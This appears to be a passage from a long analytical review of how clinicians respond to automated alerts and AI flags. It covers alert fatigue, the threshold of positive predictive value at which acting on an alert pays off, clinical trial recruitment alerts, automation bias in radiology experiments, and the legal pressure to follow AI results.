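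Nix's use of the UK Biobank figures also makes checking scans for incidental findings seem worse than it was. The article gives a specificity of 6% for the radiographers and 19% for the radiologists, but the study's counts give about 94% and 84%. Of the 979 people without a serious diagnosis, the radiographers flagged 61 and the radiologists reported findings in 158. Nix also treats the scans as brain scans, although most of the findings came from the heart and body scans. Full reading of the brain scans alone produced findings in 23 people, four of whom had a serious diagnosis, so about 19 people per 1,000 would have had a false alarm instead of 158.

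The burden on researchers also depends on the study. At Wisconsin, four neuroradiologists shared 16,400 scans over 18 years, or fewer than four per working day between them. Rowley and colleagues recommend that other research programmes consider the same practice, but a small laboratory without a radiology department, or a biobank that scans 68 people a day from neck to knee, could reasonably find the workload too great.

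Besides easy rescue, a duty could also rest on the trust that participants place in researchers, or on the obligations of publicly funded researchers as agents of the state. *A Just Standard* summarises a proposal by Susan Wolf and colleagues to base disclosure on net benefit. Researchers must disclose findings with a strong net benefit, such as a brain tumour, may disclose those with a possible net benefit, and should withhold those unlikely to help. This works better as a rule for disclosing findings than for looking for them, since someone has to read the scan before sorting its findings.

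Gibson and colleagues defend flagging with a different argument, that a false alarm makes a participant worse off, whereas a missed disease leaves the participant no worse off than before. This holds only if participants do not assume they are healthy because they were told nothing. Someone who has just had a whole-body scan and heard nothing may put off seeing a doctor about a symptom. UK Biobank now emphasises in its information for participants that the scan is not a health check and will not detect every serious disease.

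## How repeated alerts lower the response to correct ones

The radiologists who check flagged scans for UK Biobank see a handful of cases a day. A doctor in an ordinary clinic can receive that many alerts in one appointment and may dismiss most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. Clinicians can stop responding for several reasons, although the usual explanation is alert fatigue. A remedy for one reason may do nothing about another.

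### Overload, desensitisation and reasoned discounting

Overload means a clinician has too much work, or too many alerts at once, to tell useful alerts from useless ones. If overload is the cause, clinicians would respond less often when they are busier, when their patients have more illnesses and when several alerts appear together.

Desensitisation means that people stop noticing a signal they have seen many times, even if its accuracy has not changed. If this happens, the response to a new alert should peak soon after its introduction and then decline, even in a quiet clinic.

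A clinician may also have a good reason to ignore alerts, because most alerts from that source have been wrong. This reasoned discount requires neither tiredness nor inattention. If the clinician cannot tell which alerts are correct, acting on them is worthwhile only if

PPV × benefit > (1 − PPV) × cost

Acting on an alert is worthwhile on average only if the alert's positive predictive value (PPV) exceeds loss ÷ (benefit + loss), where the benefit is what the patient gains when the clinician acts on a correct alert, and the loss is the harm and wasted effort of acting on a wrong one.

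If acting on a correct alert does ten times as much good as acting on a false one does harm, the clinician should act when PPV is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. In the Tufts test of Epic's sepsis model, PPV was 14.5% per patient but only 4% per prediction. If the model alerted once per patient, acting on an alert would have an expected benefit of 1.45 and an expected harm of 0.86, where 1 is the harm from one wrong action, so the clinician should act. If the model alerted at every high score, the expected benefit would be 0.40 and the expected harm 0.96, so the clinician should ignore the alerts, including the one in 25 that is correct.

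The answer depends on whose burden is counted. A clinician who judges the benefit to be only five times the burden needs a PPV of 17% and would ignore the sepsis alerts either way. A hospital manager, who is not interrupted by the alerts, may think this negligent, though both are reasoning correctly from different estimates. The PPV needed also depends on the action. Opening the record is less burdensome than starting treatment, so a PPV too low to justify antibiotics may still justify a quick look. Even a correct alert has almost no benefit if the clinician already knows what is in it.

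People don't always follow this rule. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, in which people respond about as often as responding proves useful. Someone who matched a PPV of 14.5% would act on 14.5% of alerts and, if unable to tell correct alerts from false ones, would catch only 14.5% of the correct ones. In the example above, the same person would act on every alert if they followed the rule.

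Laboratory research on alarms suggests that people learn, consciously or not, to respond less to an unreliable alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) studied how an aid's false alarms and misses affect compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (carrying on when it is silent). Ancker and colleagues cite this study as evidence that frequent false alarms can also worsen overall task performance, because people divide their attention between relevant and irrelevant information. If so, false alerts could also harm patients who did not trigger them.

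### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

If 11% of alerts are correct, as in one of the sepsis evaluations, a reviewer who never made a mistake would override 89% of them. An override rate therefore means little unless someone judges whether the overrides were appropriate.

Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* summarises a study of outpatient clinicians around Boston, who received more than 157,000 alerts about their orders and overrode 52% of them. The researchers considered 53% of the overrides appropriate, so clinicians inappropriately overrode roughly a quarter of all alerts. This is a serious problem, but about half as large as it would be if every override were inappropriate.

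Even inappropriate overrides can have causes other than alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, point out that inappropriate overrides in the Boston study were most common for drug interaction alerts, although clinicians overrode other types more often. Clinicians who had stopped paying attention to alerts would probably have overridden all types at similar rates. These clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alerts may have been badly designed. In either case, showing severity more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

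The override rate can also fall without any change in reviewers' behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that switched off irrelevant drug alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Suppose the pharmacists had received 100 alerts and accepted seven. If the hospital removed 50 alerts that they always dismissed, they would accept seven of the remaining 50, and the override rate would be 86%. They would have 50 fewer interruptions but would be no more attentive to the correct alerts than before.

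### A test in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues tested the overload and desensitisation hypotheses using the records of 112 primary-care physicians and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics for low-income patients in and around New York. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Fixed rules triggered both kinds. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. The reminders are more informative than the drug alerts because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall, which left almost no room for a decline.

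The researchers compared clinicians with one another, adjusting for the other factors in the table.

| Difference between clinicians | Difference in acceptance of reminders (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 100 more appointments a year | 1% higher (0% to 2% higher) |
| One more reminder per appointment | 30% lower (18% to 40% lower) |
| Five percentage points more repeats | 10% lower (5% to 14% lower) |
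| One more drug alert per appointment | 91% higher (39% to 164% higher) |

A repeat is the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Repeats made up 26% of the typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts.

The number of reminders had a large effect on acceptance, while the amount of work had none. At the median of about three reminders per appointment and an acceptance rate of 20%, a clinician accepts an average of 0.60 reminders per appointment. If a fourth reminder cuts the rate by 30%, to 14%, the average falls to 0.56. With the smallest reduction in the confidence interval, it would instead rise slightly, to 0.66.

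That calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, which a comparison between clinicians cannot establish. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable. The result for drug alerts is a reason for caution, because a causal reading would mean that more drug alerts make clinicians more willing to accept reminders, which is hard to believe. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this result reflects an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take.

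Ancker and colleagues found that when clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%, so repeating an overridden drug alert almost never changed the decision. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a sign of overload, since a clinician has to read and dismiss each one. But clinicians may also override repeats because they have already decided that the patient doesn't need the test, in which case the same reminder a month later is no use to them. The researchers did not examine whether individual overrides were appropriate, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

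Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four and a half times as often as physicians at the same clinics, but still accepted less than 1% of them. One explanation Ancker and colleagues offer is that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. The same alert may be more useful to someone who is less likely to know the information already.

To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Response peaked early and then dropped for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. For two others, response rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. These results are evidence against rapid desensitisation to a particular reminder. They provide little evidence about desensitisation to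 reminders in general, because these clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 a year when the new ones were introduced.

Other evidence on alert volume is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a review and a later study that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a study in which experts judged whether overrides of drug interaction alerts were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts the clinician received at the same time. That study deserves more weight than its size suggests because it measured inappropriate overrides rather than all overrides. Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, found a similar effect outside health records. For each additional public health message clinicians received per week, the odds that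 they remembered a message's content fell by 41% (confidence interval 13% to 61%).

### What junior doctors describe

Click records do not show whether a clinician read an alert before dismissing it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites about what they were thinking when they saw alerts.

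The doctors did not notice some alerts at all, especially those that appeared as an icon rather than a pop-up. They recognised others from a title, colour or layout and dismissed them without reading further, a process one doctor compared to "whack-a-mole". The alerts they consistently found fatiguing were those that took real effort to interpret because they were wordy, ambiguous or similar to other alerts. Some doctors eventually stopped trying to interpret these and dismissed them quickly too.

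The doctors often did not find it tiring to dismiss alerts at a glance, and regarded doing so as efficient. A questionnaire that measured only how fatigued they felt could therefore miss the habit most likely to make them overlook something. Response times are also ambiguous, because a doctor may dismiss an alert quickly out of habit or expertise, and slowly because of careful thought or confusion. Some alerts that doctors nearly always dismissed were still useful as a prompt to think.

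All three mechanisms appear in the interviews. Doctors said they dismissed more alerts when they were busy. The New York study found that workload made no difference, but Ancker and colleagues measured workload by patients and appointments per year, and a clinician with an average year can still have very busy shifts. Some doctors described desensitisation, in which they became more careful after an error or a change of role, then gradually returned to clicking through alerts. Doctors also described a reasoned discount when they compared repetitive alerts to the boy who cried wolf, whom the villagers ignored because his earlier alarms were false, not because they were tired.

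Some influences don't fit these explanations well. New doctors watched colleagues click alerts away and learned that this was normal. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could assume that someone else would deal with it. Some doctors took a "not now" button as a sign that an alert could not be very important. Pagers, emails, phone calls and WhatsApp messages competed for the same attention, so a count of alerts in the health record understates what a junior doctor has to deal with.

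The doctors interviewed said they had seen missed doses and prescriptions for drugs to which the patient was allergic, and they attributed these errors to alert fatigue. Their accounts cannot establish how often such errors happen or what causes them. The doctors volunteered or were recruited through personal contacts, and the researchers did not compare their accounts with records of what they did. Still, the interviews are better evidence than override rates of why clinicians dismiss alerts, and they make a single reason unlikely.

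### How to measure a decline

Hospitals often complain of alert fatigue, but Ray and colleagues found no agreed way of measuring it in 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians. Only one review gave an operational definition, meaning a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. That definition assumes that more alerts mean more fatigue, which a study would need to test. Twelve of the reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported the override rate, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

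Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other influences. To set the baseline, a hospital would record responses for some weeks after introducing an alert, and experts would judge each response against explicit criteria. The hospital would repeat this over the following months and adjust for changes such as winter workload.

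This measure is clearly better than the override rate, but combining all appropriate responses into one rate could hide the decline in responses to correct alerts, which matters most. The table uses invented numbers for 100 alerts a month, of which 20 are correct.

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts acted on | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Wrong alerts overridden | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
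| Appropriate responses | 88% | 90% |
| Override rate | 72% | 86% |

Clinicians miss four times as many correct alerts in the sixth month, yet the rate of appropriate responses rises because they have become better at dismissing wrong ones. A hospital that uses this rate should therefore calculate it separately for correct alerts. With only 20 correct alerts a month, the hospital may wait a long time for a statistically significant result.

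Fatigue from a new alert can also be hard to detect. Clinicians who already receive dozens of alerts a day may be fatigued before the new one appears, so their response starts low and has little room to fall. Even when responses do decline, fatigue may not be the cause. If the alert has become less accurate, clinicians may respond less because they have good reason to trust it less, and urging them to concentrate would not help. Ray and colleagues describe their proposal as hypothetical and call for studies to test it.

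### Alerts about clinical trials

Researchers have tracked clinicians' responses unusually closely for alerts that prompt doctors to consider a patient for a clinical trial. These alerts are convenient to study because the same alert appears for months and referrals or enrolments are easy to count. But dismissing one rarely harms the patient, so they are a poor guide to how doctors treat a warning about sepsis.

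At the Cleveland Clinic in the US, an alert appeared when a patient's record matched some of the entry criteria for a diabetes trial. *Effect of a clinical trial alert system on physician participation* (2005), a study led by Peter Embi, compared the 12 months before the alert was introduced with the four months after. Of the 114 physicians, five referred patients before the alert and 42 did so afterwards. Referrals rose from 5.7 to 59.5 a month and enrolments from 2.9 to 6.0.

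Embi, Jain and Harris (2008), in *Physicians' perceptions of an electronic health record-based clinical trial alert approach*, report that physicians ignored the alert nearly 90% of the times it appeared. Enrolment in the trial still doubled, although the alert had failed by the usual measure. The extra work fell partly on the trial's coordinator, who had about ten referrals for each enrolment, up from about two.

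Of the 69 physicians who answered a survey afterwards, 77% had appreciated the reminder. The most common reason for dismissing it was lack of time for 37%, already knowing that the patient would not qualify for 28%, and knowing too little about the trial for 13%. The 28% were making a correct decision from information the software lacked. The share interested in future alerts rose from 73% to 87% if the alerts appeared only for patients who were very likely to be eligible. This suggests that accuracy mattered to many of them, though people are often more enthusiastic about a hypothetical alert than a real one.

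*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) tracked 178 physicians for 36 weeks. They responded to about 50% of alerts at first and 35% at the end, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. The response rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks. This is a relative decline, since a fall of 2.7 percentage points each time would have brought the rate close to zero. Ancker and colleagues give the decline as weekly, but that would have left a final response rate of about 19%.

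Referrals fell much further, from about 33% of alerts to 9%. Physicians still opened alerts, but the share of responses that led to a referral fell from roughly two in three to one in four.

This decline looks like desensitisation. Overload from the trial alert itself is an unlikely cause, since physicians received about five alerts each over 36 weeks (907 in total), according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. But physicians may instead have referred their most suitable patients early on, so that later alerts increasingly concerned people who had already declined or did not qualify. Randomly assigning physicians to receive the alerts does not settle which explanation is right, because the decline comes from comparing the same physicians at different times. *Provider Interaction With an Electronic Health Record* (2023), a second study, examined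 notifications about research and care planning and found that those after the fifth produced no further trial referrals. That result is open to the same two interpretations.

*Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (Chen, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes the THIRST Alert trial in London, which relied entirely on an alert to recruit patients. The trial compared limiting drinks to one litre a day with no limit in patients admitted with acute heart failure. An interruptive alert appeared to any prescriber who opened the medication orders of an adult who had received more than one dose of intravenous furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, within 48 hours of admission. The prescriber could choose "Yes" to enrol the patient, "No" to stop the alerts for that admission, or "Dismiss", in which case the alert came back.

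Between May and November 2023, the software displayed 1,191 of these alerts to 216 clinicians, who enrolled 23 patients, or one for about every 52 alerts. The result looks much better when counted by patient, since clinicians enrolled 23 of 145 eligible admissions (16%). They refused for 28 and let the 48 hours run out for the other 94. Patients who joined had a median of only two alerts beforehand. A doctor who reasonably dismisses an alert because a patient is in pain, then enrols her at the next alert an hour later, still has an override rate of 50%.

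Wrong flags do not explain the low response. At least 83% of the 145 admissions had a recorded diagnosis of heart failure, and all met the trial's simple entry rule. In terms of the rule for reasoned discounting, PPV was high, but the benefit to the clinician and their patient was small and uncertain because nobody knew whether restricting fluids helped. On days when clinicians received a THIRST alert, they also received a median of 28 unrelated alerts, many of which would have seemed more pressing. With 216 prescribers for 145 admissions, a doctor could also reasonably leave the decision to a colleague who knew the patient better. These explanations are guesses, because the researchers did not ask clinicians for their reasons.

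At first the alert also appeared whenever a prescriber opened the patient's chart. After 20 days the researchers removed this trigger because clinicians were receiving more alerts than expected, and they hid the alert for a month while they changed it. The median number of alerts per patient then fell from 12 to six. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the early excess may have made clinicians less receptive for the rest of the trial. If so, a hospital that starts with a low threshold and raises it later may find that clinicians remain less receptive to the alert after the change.

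Grout, Hood and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting EHR-driven recruitment strategies*, advise against alerting clinicians if many patients are eligible, partly because of alert fatigue. Flags can instead go to people whose job is to recruit. At three hospitals in Boston, Devoe, Gabbidon and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Records*, sent rule-based flags for a lung disease study to the research coordinators' inbox, without a pop-up, so clinicians had nothing to dismiss. Daily screening time fell from 123 to 29 minutes. The saving is probably exaggerated, because coordinators screened each day's patients by the old method first and so had already seen most of them.

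### What is known about AI alerts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from alerts that follow fixed rules. The New York reminders depended on age, diagnosis and the time since the last test. The trial alerts depended on matching entries in the record, and THIRST used a count of doses. As far as Newton and colleagues know, the Australian doctors used only rule-based alerts. At least two of the reviews in Ray and colleagues' sample covered AI that predicts sepsis or deterioration, but neither defined alert fatigue.

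The evidence for AI is mainly complaints, such as those from the teleradiologists about their bleed detector, the Michigan nurses about sepsis alerts and the hospital radiologists about their stroke detector. One would expect such complaints from people who are beginning to discount a tool. But nobody in these cases measured whether clinicians responded to fewer correct flags than at the start, so the complaints do not establish alert fatigue in the sense Ray and colleagues propose.

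Alarms from wearable monitors are partly comparable to AI alerts, because they too can sound repeatedly for the same patient. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerting, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Several studies linked frequent false alarms to a weaker response, and some hospitals switched alarms off to spare their nurses.

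The reasoned discount should apply to AI as much as to fixed rules, since it depends on PPV, benefit and cost rather than on how the software reaches its result. The effort of checking an alert may differ more between the two. A doctor can see at once why a rule about a penicillin allergy triggered an alert, and can dismiss it if the allergy is an old mistake in the record. The doctor may have no such quick way to check a sepsis score of 62. Newton and colleagues suggest that AI alerts could add to the mental burden if their information is complex or constantly changing.

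AI scores could make fatigue easier to measure. For example, clinicians might respond to 80% of flags scored above 0.9 in the first month and 50% in the sixth. If the same share of those flags was correct in both months, a decline in the tool's accuracy could not explain the drop. The hospital would still have to rule out changes in staff and workload before attributing the drop to fatigue.

More accurate AI may also cause the opposite problem. Newton and colleagues expect that doctors too busy to read an alert properly may automatically accept it if its source is usually right.

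## Why reviewers accept wrong flags

Reviewers can accept a flag with as little thought as they dismiss one. A coordinator who confirms an aneurysm that isn't there, or a radiologist who books an MRI for a healthy artery, makes a commission error. In experiments, trained clinicians have given worse answers after seeing wrong suggestions than they gave without the software. How often this happens in hospitals is much less certain. Fear of a lawsuit adds to the pressure to accept a doubtful flag.

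### How a suggestion enters a judgement

A mark on an image draws a radiologist's attention. A radiologist reading an unmarked brain scan may pass over a normal bend in an artery within a second. If the software has drawn a box around the bend, the radiologist studies it, and a normal structure can start to look odd under close inspection. Missing marks also affect where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists looked less often and more briefly at cancers that the software had failed to mark.

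A suggestion also gives the reviewer a starting point, and people tend to stay close to it. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the doses an AI recommended, some of them unsafe. They changed their own prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Their first prescriptions had varied widely even though everyone had the same information, so many physicians probably had no firm reason to prefer their own dose.

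Finally, a flag shifts the burden of proof to whoever disagrees with it. A radiologist who agrees can order another scan with little explanation, but one who disagrees has to be confident that the patient has no disease, which a single scan often cannot establish. They may also have to defend that view to colleagues. In a study of brain aneurysms, one radiologist said that a positive AI result unsettles referring doctors, so the radiologist has to justify a contrary opinion.

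### Wrong grades and wrong marks

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard grade of suspicion, which helps decide whether a woman needs a follow-up scan or a biopsy. The system suggested the correct category for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and then a wrong category for 12 of the other 40.

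| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggested category was too high, the equivalent of a wrong flag, inexperienced radiologists followed it the most. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the other two groups.

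The experiment did not include unaided reading for comparison, a limit the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read in any case, so the suggestions may not explain the whole gap. But a chance selection of hard cases is very unlikely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did include that comparison. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries, reading each scan once with a commercial detector's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten scans had a false mark, usually on a loop or a normal branch of an artery, and the other ten had only correct marks. The study's design favoured trust in the software, because the radiologists first saw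 five examples of correct marks and always looked at the software's marks before the original images.

The first four rows of the table cover the ten places with a false mark. Each group of three radiologists gave 30 ratings for these places.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly no aneurysm", without AI | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| "Certainly no aneurysm", with AI | 7 | 14 | 19 |
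| Follow-up MRI advised, without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Follow-up MRI advised, with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Real aneurysms found, without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Real aneurysms found, with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The share of "certainly no aneurysm" ratings fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among the inexperienced radiologists, all residents in their first year of brain imaging, and did not change among the most experienced. But a resident who moves from "certainly not" to "probably not" hasn't really accepted the flag. If only ratings of "probably" or "certainly" an aneurysm count as acceptance, the residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their advice changed more clearly than their diagnoses, because a little doubt was enough for them to recommend another scan.

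The same residents found every real aneurysm when they had the software's marks. They made 11 more correct detections and ordered 12 extra MRIs, a seemingly excellent ratio that depends on the study having roughly as many real aneurysms as false marks. Kim and colleagues estimate that in practice, with a prevalence of 2%, a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, the PPV would be 11.3%. They seem to have divided the correct flags by the wrong ones instead of by all flags. Their figures give a PPV of 10.1%, or about nine wrong flags for each correct one. If residents reacted to wrong flags as they did in the study, they would order about 12 extra MRIs for each extra aneurysm found. This estimate is rough because the study had only three residents.

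The two experiments gave different results on whether experience protects radiologists from AI errors, perhaps because the tasks differed. An expert can inspect a marked artery and recognise a normal branch, but has no equally direct way to check whether a suspicious area belongs in one BI-RADS category or the next. The most experienced group in the aneurysm study also had only three members, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

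### Physicians who could see that the software was wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers trust a tool less after seeing it fail, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because patients in both groups had the same chance of recovery.

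| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness as judged for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness as judged for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
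| True effectiveness in both groups | 0.7 − 0.2 = 50 points | 0 |

Most physicians followed the labels and still trusted them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also came to believe that an ineffective drug worked.

Part of the reason is that the physicians' own decisions kept them from seeing the evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. That was too few to show what happens without the drug, and a physician could reasonably have kept believing in a small difference between the groups. The physicians' judgment is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where the average physician left 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, yet judged the drug moderately effective in that group.

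In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability significantly affected whom they treated. A hospital therefore may not be able to prevent commission errors by choosing reviewers who say they are sceptical of AI.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible when a physician knows nothing about the disease, since doctors are trained to follow established protocols. This reasoning supports the physicians' early decisions better than their final judgements, which they made after seeing 60 outcomes. Real reviewers usually get much less feedback. A coordinator who wrongly adds a man to an aneurysm registry may get no feedback until his next ultrasound, which at Geisinger could be two to five years away.

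### How far the experiments apply to hospitals

None of these decisions affected a patient. In practice, reviewers might be more careful because a mistake could lead to an unnecessary operation, or less careful because many scans are waiting. The radiologists in the aneurysm study knew they were looking for aneurysms and probably searched more thoroughly than they would on a busy shift. Some experiments are also very small. *Do as AI say* (2021), a web-based test of advice on chest X-rays, used eight cases and mostly less experienced physicians, who may rely more on advice.

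These experiments may contain too few wrong flags to represent a real review queue, even though their software was wrong on a far larger share of all scans than a real product would be. By the estimate above, an aneurysm detector would wrongly mark about 16% of scans in practice, compared with half of the scans in the study. But a reviewer working through a queue sees only flagged cases, and for a rare finding about nine in ten of those flags could be wrong.

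Reviewers who see mostly wrong flags learn to distrust them, so they probably accept a smaller share of the wrong ones. They may still accept more wrong flags in total. Suppose one tool has a PPV of 90% and its reviewer accepts half of the wrong flags, while another has a PPV of 19% and its reviewer accepts a tenth. (These acceptance rates are invented.) Per 100 flags, the first reviewer accepts five wrong ones and the second accepts about eight. If both accept every correct flag, about 5% of the first reviewer's confirmed cases are wrong, compared with about 30% of the second's.

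Agreement with a wrong suggestion does not prove that the suggestion caused the error, because doctors and software can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) measured how often this happens in a randomised experiment that generated suggestions in both groups but showed them to only one. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who did not see it. The difference of 16 percentage points may be due to chance, and it is much smaller than the 57% that a study without the second group would have reported.

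Other experiments that compared decisions with and without advice also found that wrong advice made decisions worse, but by very different amounts. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians chose the antidepressant that experts preferred 35.7% of the time without advice and 29.9% of the time with wrong advice. Correct advice produced no significant improvement. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study of 50 general practitioners who diagnosed skin lesions, wrong advice reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. This happened even though the doctors had given their own diagnosis before they saw the advice.

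### When reviewers resist or gain overall

Clinicians do reject much of the wrong advice they receive. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images by ear specialists and residents, who gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The AI disagreed with the first diagnosis in 499 cases, and the clinicians switched to its answer in 395 of these. The AI's answer was correct in 379 of those switches and wrong in 16. The clinicians also rejected at least 33 wrong recommendations and ended with the right answer.

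Across the study, 384 wrong diagnoses became correct and 46 correct ones became wrong. Bad advice can explain at most 13 of the 46, because in the other 33 the AI's answer matched the clinician's correct first answer. The large net gain depended on the AI being nearly always right when its answer differed from the clinician's. Professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements and senior residents in 84%, so the more experienced clinicians again accepted it less often, although rejecting this AI's answer was often a mistake.

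Radiology residents in Romania also changed their minds less than the mammography experiment might suggest. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents graded 223 breasts, then reassessed them at least four weeks later with access to the AI output and their own first grades. They changed the category in 9.7% of readings. Of the breasts rated suspicious by expert consensus, the residents graded 72.0% as suspicious the first time and 82.3% the second. Some of this improvement may have come from rereading the images, since no comparison group reread them without AI. Seeing their first grades may also have anchored the residents, as a software suggestion can.

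A study that includes only correct output can measure the benefit of flags, but not how people respond to wrong ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye on chest X-rays for which the software was always right about whether a lung had collapsed. In 339 cases physicians first missed a subtle collapse, and in 211 of these they wanted a CT scan after seeing the software's mark. They might have been equally willing to scan healthy patients after a false mark, but the study did not test this.

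Unlike image detectors, chatbots and other large language models can give reasons along with a diagnosis, and a fluent explanation might make a wrong answer harder to reject. The evidence so far is mixed. Sánchez (2026), in the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis from written cases, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians did not simply adopt its answers, and they would have scored higher if they had. In another trial in the review, wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had received training in AI literacy. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from reliance on AI limited because the studies are small or non-randomised, so the review does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

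Together, these studies make it very likely that wrong flags cause some commission errors, especially among inexperienced reviewers. The drop of 60 percentage points in the mammography experiment is a poor estimate of how many errors wrong flags cause. Studies with an unaided comparison mostly found smaller effects, and none of them measured how often reviewers confirm wrong flags during routine care.

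### The legal risk of disagreeing

A reviewer may also accept a flag without believing it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI result for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Some of the teleradiologists surveyed about their bleed detector had similar legal worries. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the software's marks permanently in the image archive, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them.

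Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this fear is realistic. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, March 2026), researchers described a lawsuit to 282 people. An AI had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

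Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI result, and 106 of 142 (nearly 75%) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan both before and after seeing the AI result, and 74 of 140 (53%) found a breach. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions.

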